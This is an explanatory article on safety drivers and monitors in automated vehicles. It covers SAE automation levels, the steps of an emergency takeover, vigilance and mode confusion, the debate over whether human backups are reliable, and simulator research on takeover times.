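# Safety drivers in automated vehicles: emergency takeover and training

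## What a safety operator does

A safety operator is a person employed to ride in an automated vehicle, watch how it drives, and intervene when it goes wrong. Most work for developers of robotaxis, automated trucks and shuttles, or for contractors that supply their crews. Having an operator on board lets a company test unfinished driving software on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. How much the operator protects those people is disputed, partly because the operator may have to act within a few seconds after hours of having nothing to do.

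The job has several titles. "Safety driver" usually means an operator in the driver's seat, and some robotaxi companies prefer "safety monitor". The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary guide from an industry group, calls the operator an "in-vehicle fallback test driver", whose two functions are to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle during one. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, calls its operators "autonomous specialists". While the automation drives, they do no steering, navigation or path planning, but oversee the vehicle and stay ready to take control, according to *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues. On other trips, such as mapping runs, they may drive the vehicle themselves.

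The consortium advises starting each shift with a check of tyres, lights and sensors and a briefing on what the system is known to handle badly. It also advises that operators not eat or touch a phone on the road, and that they get a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving as a baseline. In early testing, a second employee, the co-driver, takes notes and talks to the control centre so that the operator can keep watching the road. New recruits may begin by riding along. Sixth Tone's *On the Go* follows a 43-year-old recruit whom Baidu had hired for its robotaxis in Wuhan. She sat nervously in the passenger seat while her coach sat in the driver's seat without holding the wheel.

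### Who may have to intervene, and with what controls

Of all safety operators, the test driver behind the wheel has the most controls, and can use the brake, accelerator, steering and gear selector at any moment. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's rules for testing automated vehicles, requires the test driver to monitor the driving environment, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. The manufacturer must also certify that each test driver has held a licence for three years, has a nearly clean driving record and has finished the company's training programme.

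A safety monitor in the front passenger seat can usually only stop the car. The Japan Times (2021) reported that at Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, the operator in that seat had a red button to do this. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, moved its safety drivers to the passenger side in Houston and kept a stop control within their reach, according to Fortune (2024); GM told investors that this was "driverless testing", where "driverless" means, as it often does, only that nobody is in the driver's seat.

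Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows the problem with putting a safety monitor out of reach of the driving controls. Electrek reported that for the first two months, monitors sat in the passenger seat with a finger ready on a stop button. Teslarati described one pressing "Stop in Lane" on the centre touchscreen when the car had trouble with a delivery truck that was parking. Stopping ends the immediate danger but leaves the car standing in traffic. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a ride in which the monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, walk round to the driver's seat and make the left turn manually. Stopping in lane is tolerable for most failures on a slow city street but much worse on a highway. Tesla moved its monitors behind the wheel on 1 September 2025, as it took the service onto highways, though Automotive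 World's *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver's seat* notes that a stricter Texas law took effect at the same time.

Shuttle attendants ride, often standing, in small, slow automated buses that are often built without a steering wheel or pedals. They typically have an emergency stop button, and some have a hand-held controller for driving the shuttle at low speed. California defines a "driver's seat" as any sitting or standing position from which a person can perform the driving task. Under that wording, an attendant is in the driver's seat when holding a working controller, but not with only a stop button.

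The private driver of a partly automated car has the same controls as a test driver but no training programme. The car steers and manages its speed, while the driver must supervise constantly and take over when the automation fails, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford's system, BlueCruise, requires a subscription for its hands-free mode, and the warnings about its limits are in the owner's manual.

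Some companies also employ remote operators, who watch or advise vehicles over a data link.

### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale is based on the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there. It does not include choosing the destination. The fallback is whoever takes over that task, or brings the vehicle to a stable stop (a "minimal risk condition"), after a failure or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. That domain is the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as certain roads, weather or hours of the day.

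| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who must watch the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The system | The driver, throughout | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The system | The person in the driver's seat, when the vehicle issues a request |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system | The system, which stops the vehicle safely by itself |

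The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay explanation of the SAE standard, gives a simple test: if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software together count as an automated driving system because they do the whole driving task while engaged. The Level 3 user may look away from the road but must stay available. According to the SAE role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this "fallback-ready user" must be receptive to a request to intervene and respond in a timely manner, and must also be receptive to failures elsewhere in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp than the table suggests. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision of the standard allowed for some automated fallback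 at Level 3 and some alerts to the people on board at Level 4.

People often misunderstand two aspects of the scale. A level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one car can run at Level 2 on the highway and at Level 0 on the next street. The design of the system also determines the role of the person in the seat, regardless of what that person is actually doing. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on but is still the driver.

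### Why a Level 4 vehicle under test still carries a person

A Level 4 system by definition needs no human fallback, yet most of the safety operators in this account ride in vehicles whose developers are aiming at Level 4. This is because the level describes what the developers designed the system to do, and they test it to find out whether it does. Favaro and colleagues write that Waymo's system is Level 4 and does not depend on a person for safe performance, but that during testing a specialist is often there to take control in situations beyond its current capabilities. Under California law, an autonomous test vehicle keeps that legal status even when a person on board monitors it and acts as fallback.

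California law also requires a manufacturer to log 50,000 automated miles with a test driver before it can apply to test without one. The requirement is 500,000 miles for heavy trucks and 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. The state adopted these rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies tend to remove the operator gradually. Motional, which Hyundai backs, offered rides through Uber in Las Vegas with someone behind the wheel before it sent out cars with nobody behind the wheel, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Tesla began rides without a monitor in a few cars in January 2026, while the rest of the Austin fleet kept their monitors, as Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety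 drivers* reported.

The vehicle may carry a Level 4 label, but the test driver's job is much like a Level 2 driver's. Both must watch everything constantly and act without being prompted. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* uses cases like this to argue that an SAE level indicates very little about how people are involved in running a vehicle. Koopman classifies the work by role instead, and counts both drivers as "supervisors", who must notice trouble and intervene even when the vehicle gives no signal.

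### The steps of a takeover

A takeover is the change from automated to manual control, whether the person starts it or the vehicle requests it. It has five steps, which can overlap.

Suppose a safety driver is travelling at 45 mph, and the software has failed to register a lorry stopped halfway across the lane ahead. The driver must first notice the lorry, then understand both that it is in the way and that the car is not going to slow for it. People driving for themselves know whether they are about to brake, but an operator has to infer whether the car will brake from how it behaves, and a car that will brake late looks for a while exactly like one that will not brake at all. Favaro and colleagues also distinguish looking at a threat from understanding the need for action, and consider this understanding a better measure of engagement than eyes on the road or hands on the wheel.

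The driver then decides whether to leave the automation alone, brake, or steer around the hazard, and acts by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel. Finally, the driver stabilises the vehicle, because after braking hard or swerving they are driving manually and have to keep the car in its lane and clear of the traffic behind. A monitor in the passenger seat goes through the same first steps but has fewer options, and after pressing the button depends on the car to carry out the stop.

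Two intervals measure whether this is fast enough. Takeover time runs from the request or the visible hazard to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the same starting point to the moment at which a crash can no longer be avoided. If the driver can only brake, the budget is roughly

d/v − v/(2a)

where d is the distance at which the hazard comes into view, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. Say the lorry comes into view at 100 metres and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. At 45 mph (about 20 metres per second) the budget is about 3.5 seconds. At 70 mph the same 100 metres leave just under one second, for noticing, understanding and deciding together. Takeover time covers nothing after the first input, so a quick takeover can still be a bad one.

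### Takeover requests and silent failures

A takeover request is a warning from the vehicle, such as a chime, a light or a vibration, that the person must resume control. With this warning, they don't have to notice the problem themselves, but they still have to work out what it is. Level 3 automation depends on the vehicle giving this warning.

In a silent failure, the system gives no warning, and the person must detect the problem unaided. Level 2 drivers have to expect this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry association, describes them as always ready to take control "with or without warning". A silent failure can happen even when nothing is broken. According to the NTSB, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors too easily misidentify signs and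 bridges as cars. A driver approaching a stopped car at 70 mph gets no sign that the cruise control won't slow down, unless a separate collision warning goes off.

A disengagement usually means any switch-off of the automation during a drive, whether by the person or by the system. California's earlier testing rules counted only switch-offs prompted by a failure or a safety need, but people in the industry also used the word for routine ones, such as for an operator's rest break. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium stopped using the term because of this inconsistency.

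### How a person on watch can fail

People in the field use five easily confused terms for the ways a supervisor can fail to act in time.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. It can affect even someone who slept well and is looking at the road.

Fatigue is a decline in alertness and in mental and physical performance that may come from poor sleep or from the task itself. Fatigue from a monotonous task overlaps with vigilance decrement, but a badly rested operator is fatigued from the start of the shift. Fatigue can impair both monitoring before a takeover and steering after it.

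Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well so far. It grows more with the system's good record than with time spent monitoring, and it can affect people who are wide awake.

Distraction means turning attention from the driving scene to something else, such as a phone or a conversation. A distracted operator is still able to pay attention, so the lapse can end as soon as they look up, but by then the time available to take over may have run out.

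Mode confusion is a false belief about which functions the automation is performing or who is in control. An operator may be rested, attentive and watching a hazard approach, and still do nothing because they think the car is handling it.

Mode confusion could arise in BlueCruise, which has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, each with its own icon on the instrument panel. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system automatically switches to hands-required mode, and a driver who misses the change of icon may believe that hands-free driving is still allowed. A driver monitoring system, which uses cameras or other sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issues alerts, can detect averted eyes far more easily than a mistaken belief about the current mode.

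Mode confusion often comes from a faulty mental model, the operator's understanding of what the system can do and where it fails. Mode confusion concerns what the car is doing now, while a mental model lasts from one drive to the next and affects where the operator looks for trouble. A new release of the driving software can make that mental model outdated overnight, because it may fix a weakness the operator has learned to watch for and introduce another without changing how the car looks.

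## Three views of the human backup

People who build, regulate and study automated vehicles hold three main views of the person on board. Some think that nobody can reliably watch a machine that hardly ever fails, so a safe design must not depend on anyone doing so. Test developers and, for somewhat different reasons, many unions think that a company can select, train and supervise operators who do it well enough. Safety investigators and some engineers say that the operator's performance depends on working conditions, such as how clearly the car shows what it is doing and how the employer runs the shifts.

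### The case that a person cannot be relied on

The psychological argument is older than automated cars. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The designer can only automate what somebody knows how to specify, so the operator keeps an odd assortment of tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that automating everything else makes people worse at these two tasks.

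Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened and more skill than normal is needed.

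The operator also has to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting on the plant and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The operator must also know what the plant is doing at the moment, which takes time to learn. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act at once must do so with very little information.

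Bainbridge thought watching was the harder task, although it looks easier. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching. Somebody must then notice when the alarm itself is broken, and an operator who has seen it work for a long time will not check it properly. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask the operator to judge whether the automation is doing the job well, when the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

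Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops. A person can handle a process that allows several minutes of thought. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. By this standard, a safety driver is a poor backup on a highway, with less than one second to act in the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped lorry at 70 mph.

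Safety operators in cars have some advantages over operators in process plants. Traffic is more interesting than a steady gauge, and many safety operators still drive by hand on other trips, which should slow their loss of skill. But the software failures they are waiting for can be rare on even the busiest street. People who defend trained operators can also cite Bainbridge, who suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and practice on a realistic simulator wherever people need fast reactions. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

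Waymo's engineers saw much of this in their own cars. In 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still a project inside Google, it let Google employees who had not worked on the system use an early version on freeways. The software kept the car in its lane and managed its speed, while the employees had to watch it continuously and be ready to take over. They had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do. The company told them the system was experimental, and they knew the company was monitoring them.

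Even so, Favaro and colleagues report that the in-car footage showed people absorbed in their personal devices and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps (involuntary lapses into sleep lasting seconds), and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of drives longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15 minutes. These effects appeared within two weeks of continued use, and by the end of the programme every participant had clearly been inattentive at times.

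Longer drives give more opportunity for at least one lapse, which explains part of the gap between 66% and 11%, but probably not all of it. If lapses came at a steady rate per minute, the long drives would have had to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce this gap, or about an hour and a half if the short drives lasted ten minutes. The figures are therefore consistent with people getting worse as the drive went on, but they don't prove it.

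Waymo gives the trial as one of its reasons for pursuing Level 4. Waymo sells Level 4 rides, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the footage also embarrassed its own staff and product. The trial is good evidence about ordinary people with brief training, but Google did not test professional operators. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to measure how strongly better automation weakens human intervention.

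### The case for a trained operator

Waymo rejects any dependence on private drivers, yet it puts people behind the wheel to test its software. It justifies this partly on the grounds that its specialists are needed only until the software is ready to drive without them, whereas the safety design of a partly automated car always depends on the driver. The specialists are also prepared differently from private drivers. Contractors employ them and train them in classrooms, on closed courses and in defensive driving. New specialists ride with a second specialist before they can qualify to work alone, and then only on certain software releases.

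Favaro and colleagues describe some of the employees' behaviour in the Google trial as deliberate, and an employer can deal with that by banning phones and checking the footage. Rules can't prevent drowsiness, so Waymo also runs a fatigue programme. A second person in the car only partly solves these problems, because that person sits to the side without a clear view of the operator's face and may not want to report a colleague.

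The temporary nature of the job creates a difficulty, because the operator has less and less to do as the software approaches the point where nobody is needed. Favaro and colleagues warn about industry guidance that test drivers of late-stage prototypes may not need as much specialised training as those of early ones. They write that these drivers may need less training on the software's weaknesses, but that a prototype that drives well also gives them less to do, which could worsen fatigue and complacency.

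Defenders of road testing can accept an imperfect safety driver. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on the rationale for the practice, grants that testing puts the public at risk and that nobody expects the cars or the safety drivers to be faultless. It considers how much risk testing creates and whether society already tolerates risk of that kind. It compares testing to teenage learners driving on public roads with an adult beside them. The comparison is fair about the principle, but it probably makes the safety driver seem more reliable than they are, because a good prototype makes too few mistakes to keep them alert the way a learner's mistakes do.

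California's testing rules follow this reasoning. The state requires test miles, relies on the operator to protect the public during them, and uses them to judge when the operator can be removed.

The Teamsters, a union that represents truck, delivery and other drivers, want the operator to stay after testing ends. In August 2026 their California branch sued the state's motor vehicle department for lifting a ban on heavy automated trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026). The branch claims the department skipped a required study of the economic impact, but the union's co-chair Peter Finn also argues on safety grounds that automated vehicles cannot deal with circumstances nobody anticipated. Jack Maier, a union member who drives a UPS van in Massachusetts, gave an example from his own work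 in the Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025), saying that when a ball rolls into the street he knows a small child isn't far behind.

Some safety researchers sympathize with this view. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that human variability, often seen as a source of error, is an indispensable asset. But Maier's example involves a person who is driving, whereas under the laws his union wants, the person would mostly be watching. Bainbridge argues that watching erodes the readiness that makes an experienced driver good.

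The unions have a stronger case when problems unfold slowly. Finn pointed to automated vehicles that blocked emergency crews, and to a 2025 blackout in San Francisco that left Waymo taxis stuck in the road. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic quoted in a Teamsters press release, feared that robotaxis that freeze in front of an ambulance could kill people. A person on board with a steering wheel could move a frozen car within a minute or so. They would not need quick reactions, or constant attention, since anyone in the car would notice that it had stopped.

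There are other remedies for this besides an operator in every vehicle. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 sets rules for remote drivers and requires "local incident technicians" who can go to the scene (Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). Labour organisations were among its supporters. Most of its requirements take effect in July 2028.

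### What legislators have asked for

Calls for an onboard operator differ in how much that person would have to do. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025), a bill that the Teamsters support, would bar automated vehicles from carrying passengers or goods unless a "human safety operator" is physically present and able to monitor the vehicle and intervene. The bill gives "operating or shutting off the vehicle" as examples of intervening, so a monitor with only a stop button might well qualify. The operator must meet existing state and federal qualifications, but the bill has no provisions on training for the particular system, breaks or checking that the operator is awake.

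A Texas bill would have required trained operators, which the Teamsters (2025) called "common sense" when the trucking company Aurora began running trucks in the state with nobody on board. In October 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require an operator able to intervene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). US Senator Josh Hawley drafted a bill that would require a human safety operator behind the wheel of automated vehicles at all times, according to Reason's *MAGA Conservatives, Unions Want To Crush Driverless Trucks* (2025).

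A bill in the House of Representatives takes a narrower approach. It would create federal rules for automated trucks and buses and require a person on board only when the vehicle carries children or loads that need hazardous-materials placards (Cannon, 2026, *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*). A human operator is an imperfect safeguard, but is worth more on a petrol tanker because each crash the operator prevents is likely to be worse, even though the cargo doesn't make the operator more attentive.

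Opponents say operator mandates are about jobs. *Embracing the future*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that their deeper purpose is to protect existing workers from technological change. Supporters openly include jobs among their reasons. Hawley cited both safety and working people, and the Boston proposal would also require a study of the effects on ride-share drivers' employment. A law written to save jobs could still save lives, so the motive doesn't settle the safety question. More important, industry representatives told the Worcester Business Journal that automated vehicles already reduce the frequency and severity of collisions. If that is right, supporters of a permanent operator have to show that the person prevents some of the crashes that remain.

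### The case that it depends on the arrangements around the person

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, accepts most of the psychology in Bainbridge's argument. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* at a 2026 meeting on two BlueCruise crashes that killed three people. She said decades of research had found people poorly suited to monitoring automation. She cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers detected fewer conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the airspace themselves, and the difference was larger in heavy traffic. She also said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane-centring because she knows she will get distracted.

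Homendy criticized carmakers, who test these systems to their own standards, and what she called insufficient federal oversight, rather than calling for the human to be removed from the loop. On this view, designers and regulators should expect people to monitor poorly and plan for it with features such as automatic braking and better attention monitoring. Attention monitoring may not solve the problem either. Homendy cited a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT in which drivers learned the sequence of their car's safeguards and found opportunities to do other things. All of this concerns private drivers. Test operators have employers who can review footage and take them off the road, although operators can also learn how to pass a camera's attention checks.

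Koopman, the safety engineer who classifies these jobs by role, is mainly concerned with who is responsible for a missed intervention. Some mistakes are the operator's own fault, such as, in his example, arriving for a shift under the influence and evading the company's screening. Others result from poor procedures or a poor interface. A company can also put an operator in a position where a mistake is bound to happen eventually, and Koopman thinks it unjust to make that person the scapegoat for an unsafe way of running the vehicle. He adds that victims should not have to work out how to divide the blame before they receive compensation. These questions became urgent after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

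In practice, companies cannot assess the operator and the software separately. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask developers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a test programme is safe enough. It has to account for the failures the developer expects and for how well human supervisors actually cope with such failures. They also argue that supervision can become harder as the automation matures.

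People who say "it depends" can easily defend that view after a crash, because they can almost always find a bad interface or a careless employer. To guide anyone in advance, they have to say which arrangements work and how much each one helps.

### The arithmetic of missed rescues

A simple product lies behind much of the dispute:

crash rate = failures needing rescue per mile × share of rescues missed

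A failure needing rescue is one that would end in a crash if nobody intervened. The operator misses a rescue by acting too late, wrongly or not at all. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real vehicle or operator.

| Miles per failure needing rescue | Share of rescues missed | Crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles with nobody on board |
|---|---|---|---|
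| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Between the first row and the third, the software comes to fail 50 times less often, but the operator becomes 50 times more likely to miss a rescue, so the public is no safer. In the second row the public is worse off than with the cruder software, because the operator's attention has fallen faster than the failure rate. A developer who relaxed supervision at that point because the car was driving better would increase the danger further.

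The last column shows that even a poor watcher is useful. An operator who misses 1 rescue in 20 still prevents 19 crashes out of 20. Removing that person from a car that fails every 50,000 miles would raise the crash rate twentyfold. The argument that people cannot be relied on is therefore a strong one against building a permanent product that depends on them, but a much weaker one for testing unfinished software without them.

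The share of missed rescues can rise even if the operator is paying as much attention as before. Suppose that in a million miles a car has 1,000 failures. In 980 of them it drifts slowly out of its lane, and the operator catches every one. The other 20 are sudden, and the operator misses one. Engineers then fix the drifting. The car now fails once every 50,000 miles instead of once every 1,000, and the share missed rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the same change as between the first and third rows of the table. The operator is just as alert, but the easy rescues are gone. Coffee and extra breaks would not help much here, but an automatic brake or an earlier warning might.

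The formula leaves out crashes that operators cause, for instance by braking hard needlessly when another vehicle is close behind. The share of failures that operators miss is also difficult to measure on the road. At one failure per 50,000 miles, a fleet would have to drive 10 million miles to produce 200 failures. If operators missed 1 in 20, the developer would have only about ten crashes from which to estimate the share. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from simulators and test tracks, where researchers can stage failures at will.

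### Where the views disagree on the facts

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, but much of it depends on things researchers can measure.

The most basic question is whether people can take over in the time they have and drive well once they do. If even alert, practised operators often need more time than they have at highway speed, only slower speeds or automatic braking can make the arrangement safe, because better selection and supervision won't solve the problem.

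If safety drivers can take over in an emergency when alert, it matters how long they stay alert. In the Google trial, alertness declined steeply among people with two hours of training. Those who favour professional operators need to show that alertness declines much more slowly in a paid, trained and supervised person, both during a single drive and over months of uneventful shifts. Those who emphasise design need to show that cameras and alerts keep people's minds on the road as well as their eyes.

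Companies can train operators for known failures, but operators may meet failures that nobody has seen. Training therefore raises the separate questions of whether practice carries over to unfamiliar failures and how long the benefit lasts. If operators prevent crashes on real roads at a useful rate, the effect should be visible in collision records, provided that anyone can separate the operator's contribution from the software's.

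## How quickly and how well people take over

Whether a safety operator can prevent a crash depends on how quickly they respond and how they then use the wheel and pedals. Researchers have measured both many times, mostly in driving simulators with ordinary licence holders who receive a takeover request. Far fewer experiments test the silent failures that a safety operator has to catch.

### What researchers measure

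In a typical experiment, cameras film the driver while a computer logs the steering and pedals. Researchers then measure how long after the takeover request the driver looks at the road, puts a hand on the wheel and makes the first deliberate input, which ends the takeover time. Because people can nudge the wheel or rest a foot on a pedal accidentally, researchers use a threshold to identify deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual threshold as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal position above 10%.

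Some researchers end the measurement earlier, when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button to switch off the automation. Liang and colleagues exclude these times from their analysis. Getting ready to drive is close to a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one, whereas the time to a deliberate input also includes deciding what to do.

Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by what happens after the driver takes control. A common measure is the minimum time to collision, where time to collision is the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. Others are the peak deceleration, the sideways acceleration, how far the car strays from its lane and whether it hits anything. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in use and found no agreed standard. The choice matters because the indicators can conflict. For example, a driver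 who brakes very hard scores well on time to collision with the obstacle ahead but may get hit from behind.

### How much time there is

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when a stopped car comes into view 150 metres ahead. At that speed the stopped car is 5.0 seconds away. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared needs v²/(2a), or 64 metres, to bring the car to rest. At 30 metres per second the car covers 64 metres in 2.1 seconds, so braking must begin at least 2.1 seconds before the moment at which the car would otherwise hit. (The stop itself takes 4.3 seconds, because the car is slowing down all the while.) The time budget is therefore

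150/30 − 30/(2 × 7) = 5.0 − 2.1 = 2.9 seconds

in which the driver has to notice, understand and act.

In this situation, a driver who touches the brake after 2.0 seconds but slows at only 4 metres per second squared hits the stopped car at 30 mph. Another driver who takes 2.8 seconds but brakes at the full 7 stops with less than two metres to spare. Judged on takeover time alone, the driver who crashed did better. Takeover time still matters, because a driver who brakes fully but starts at 3.5 seconds, about 0.6 seconds too late to stop in time, hits the car at 37 mph.

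At 67 mph, a driver can start to swerve slightly later than they would have to start braking to a full stop, because a firm swerve of 4 metres per second squared moves the car 3 metres sideways in about 1.7 seconds at any speed. Swerving only works if the next lane is empty, and checking the lane takes up some of the available time.

The slowest drivers matter most here, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Suppose they have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, which is typical of these experiments, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed times. Half of the responses would come within 2.5 seconds, but one in 20 would take about 5 seconds or longer, and one in 100 would take more than 6.6 seconds. About a third would miss the 2.9-second budget, even though the average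 is within it.

If the spread in takeover times comes from some people always being slow, a company hiring operators can screen them out, but screening won't eliminate slow takeovers if everyone is slow now and then. Experiments in which each person takes over only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the reviews found

The largest pool of experimental results in Liang and colleagues' review comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 cases from 129 studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across cases and averaged 2.72 seconds. The range is so wide partly because some experimenters told people to react as fast as possible, while others gave them up to a minute.

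Most of these researchers use "time budget" to mean the whole time to collision when the request is made, including the seconds needed for braking. This section calls that longer interval the lead time to avoid confusion. Gold (2013), Dogan (2021), Shahini (2023) and Wu (2024) each led an experiment that varied the lead time. The first four columns of the table come from Liang and colleagues, and the last column is the lead time minus the mean takeover time and the time needed to brake at 7 metres per second squared.

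| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Lead time (s) | Mean takeover time (s) | Time to spare (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 120 | 5 | 2.10 | 0.5 |
| Gold | 120 | 7 | 2.89 | 1.7 |
| Dogan | 110 | 4 | 2.28 | −0.5 |
| Dogan | 110 | 8 | 2.80 | 3.0 |
| Shahini | 64 | 5 | 2.05 | 1.7 |
| Shahini | 64 | 10 | 2.60 | 6.1 |
| Wu | 60 | 3 | 2.07 | −0.3 |
| Wu | 60 | 15 | 3.08 | 10.7 |

Drivers given more lead time took only half a second to a second longer to take over, so they had nearly all of the extra time left to handle the situation well. Drivers with less lead time responded faster, but only up to a point. With the shortest lead times in Dogan's and Wu's experiments, the average driver responded in just over two seconds, which was already too late to stop by braking alone. A researcher who looked only at takeover time would wrongly conclude that short lead times are better.

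Another experiment in the review, by Clark and Feng, didn't fit this pattern; drivers responded slightly faster with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5. But Zhang and colleagues found across their studies that longer lead times go with slower and better takeovers. Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis, one of the review's main sources, also reported that the time available significantly affects both the speed and the outcome of takeovers.

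Liang and colleagues calculated that the lead times experimenters recommended left an average of 6.0 seconds after the driver's first input, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They propose that cars predict how long the driver will need and add a margin. They also hypothesize that results get worse again if the warning comes much too early, and they recommend testing this. The decline would mostly be in comfort and efficiency, although a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

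Dense traffic slows takeovers more than a phone conversation does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Traffic probably adds more delay because a driver who wants to steer around the obstacle has to find a gap first. Older drivers in the same experiment were no slower. Li and colleagues did find a difference among people who had been reading, where older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. The standard deviation within each age group was about 1.8 seconds, more than twice the difference between the two averages, so age would be a poor way to choose operators.

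Tasks involving a hand-held device stand out among those that lengthen takeover time, according to Pipkorn's *The automation effect* (2020), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Many of the factors that delay a driver's first input also make the driving after it worse. One reason is that a driver who starts late is closer to the obstacle and has to manoeuvre more sharply, even with perfect judgement.

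### Recent experiments on readiness

Researchers have more recently tried to identify what makes a driver ready before the request arrives. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers each take over nine times on a simulated motorway. The drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty until the request came, 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash scene. The researchers measured situational awareness, meaning how well the driver perceives, understands and anticipates the scene, and spare capacity, meaning how capable drivers feel minus how demanding they find the situation.

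An analysis of 466 takeovers found that drivers with more situational awareness responded faster, especially in their reflex-like first movements. Spare mental capacity had more influence overall on the quality of the takeover. This fits the earlier example of the driver who reacted quickly but braked too gently, since a driver who knows something is wrong can start braking quickly, but choosing and carrying out the right manoeuvre takes mental effort. The result is weakened by the drivers rating themselves after each takeover, because someone who has just handled one badly is likely to report that it was hard. The researchers also measured eye movements, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

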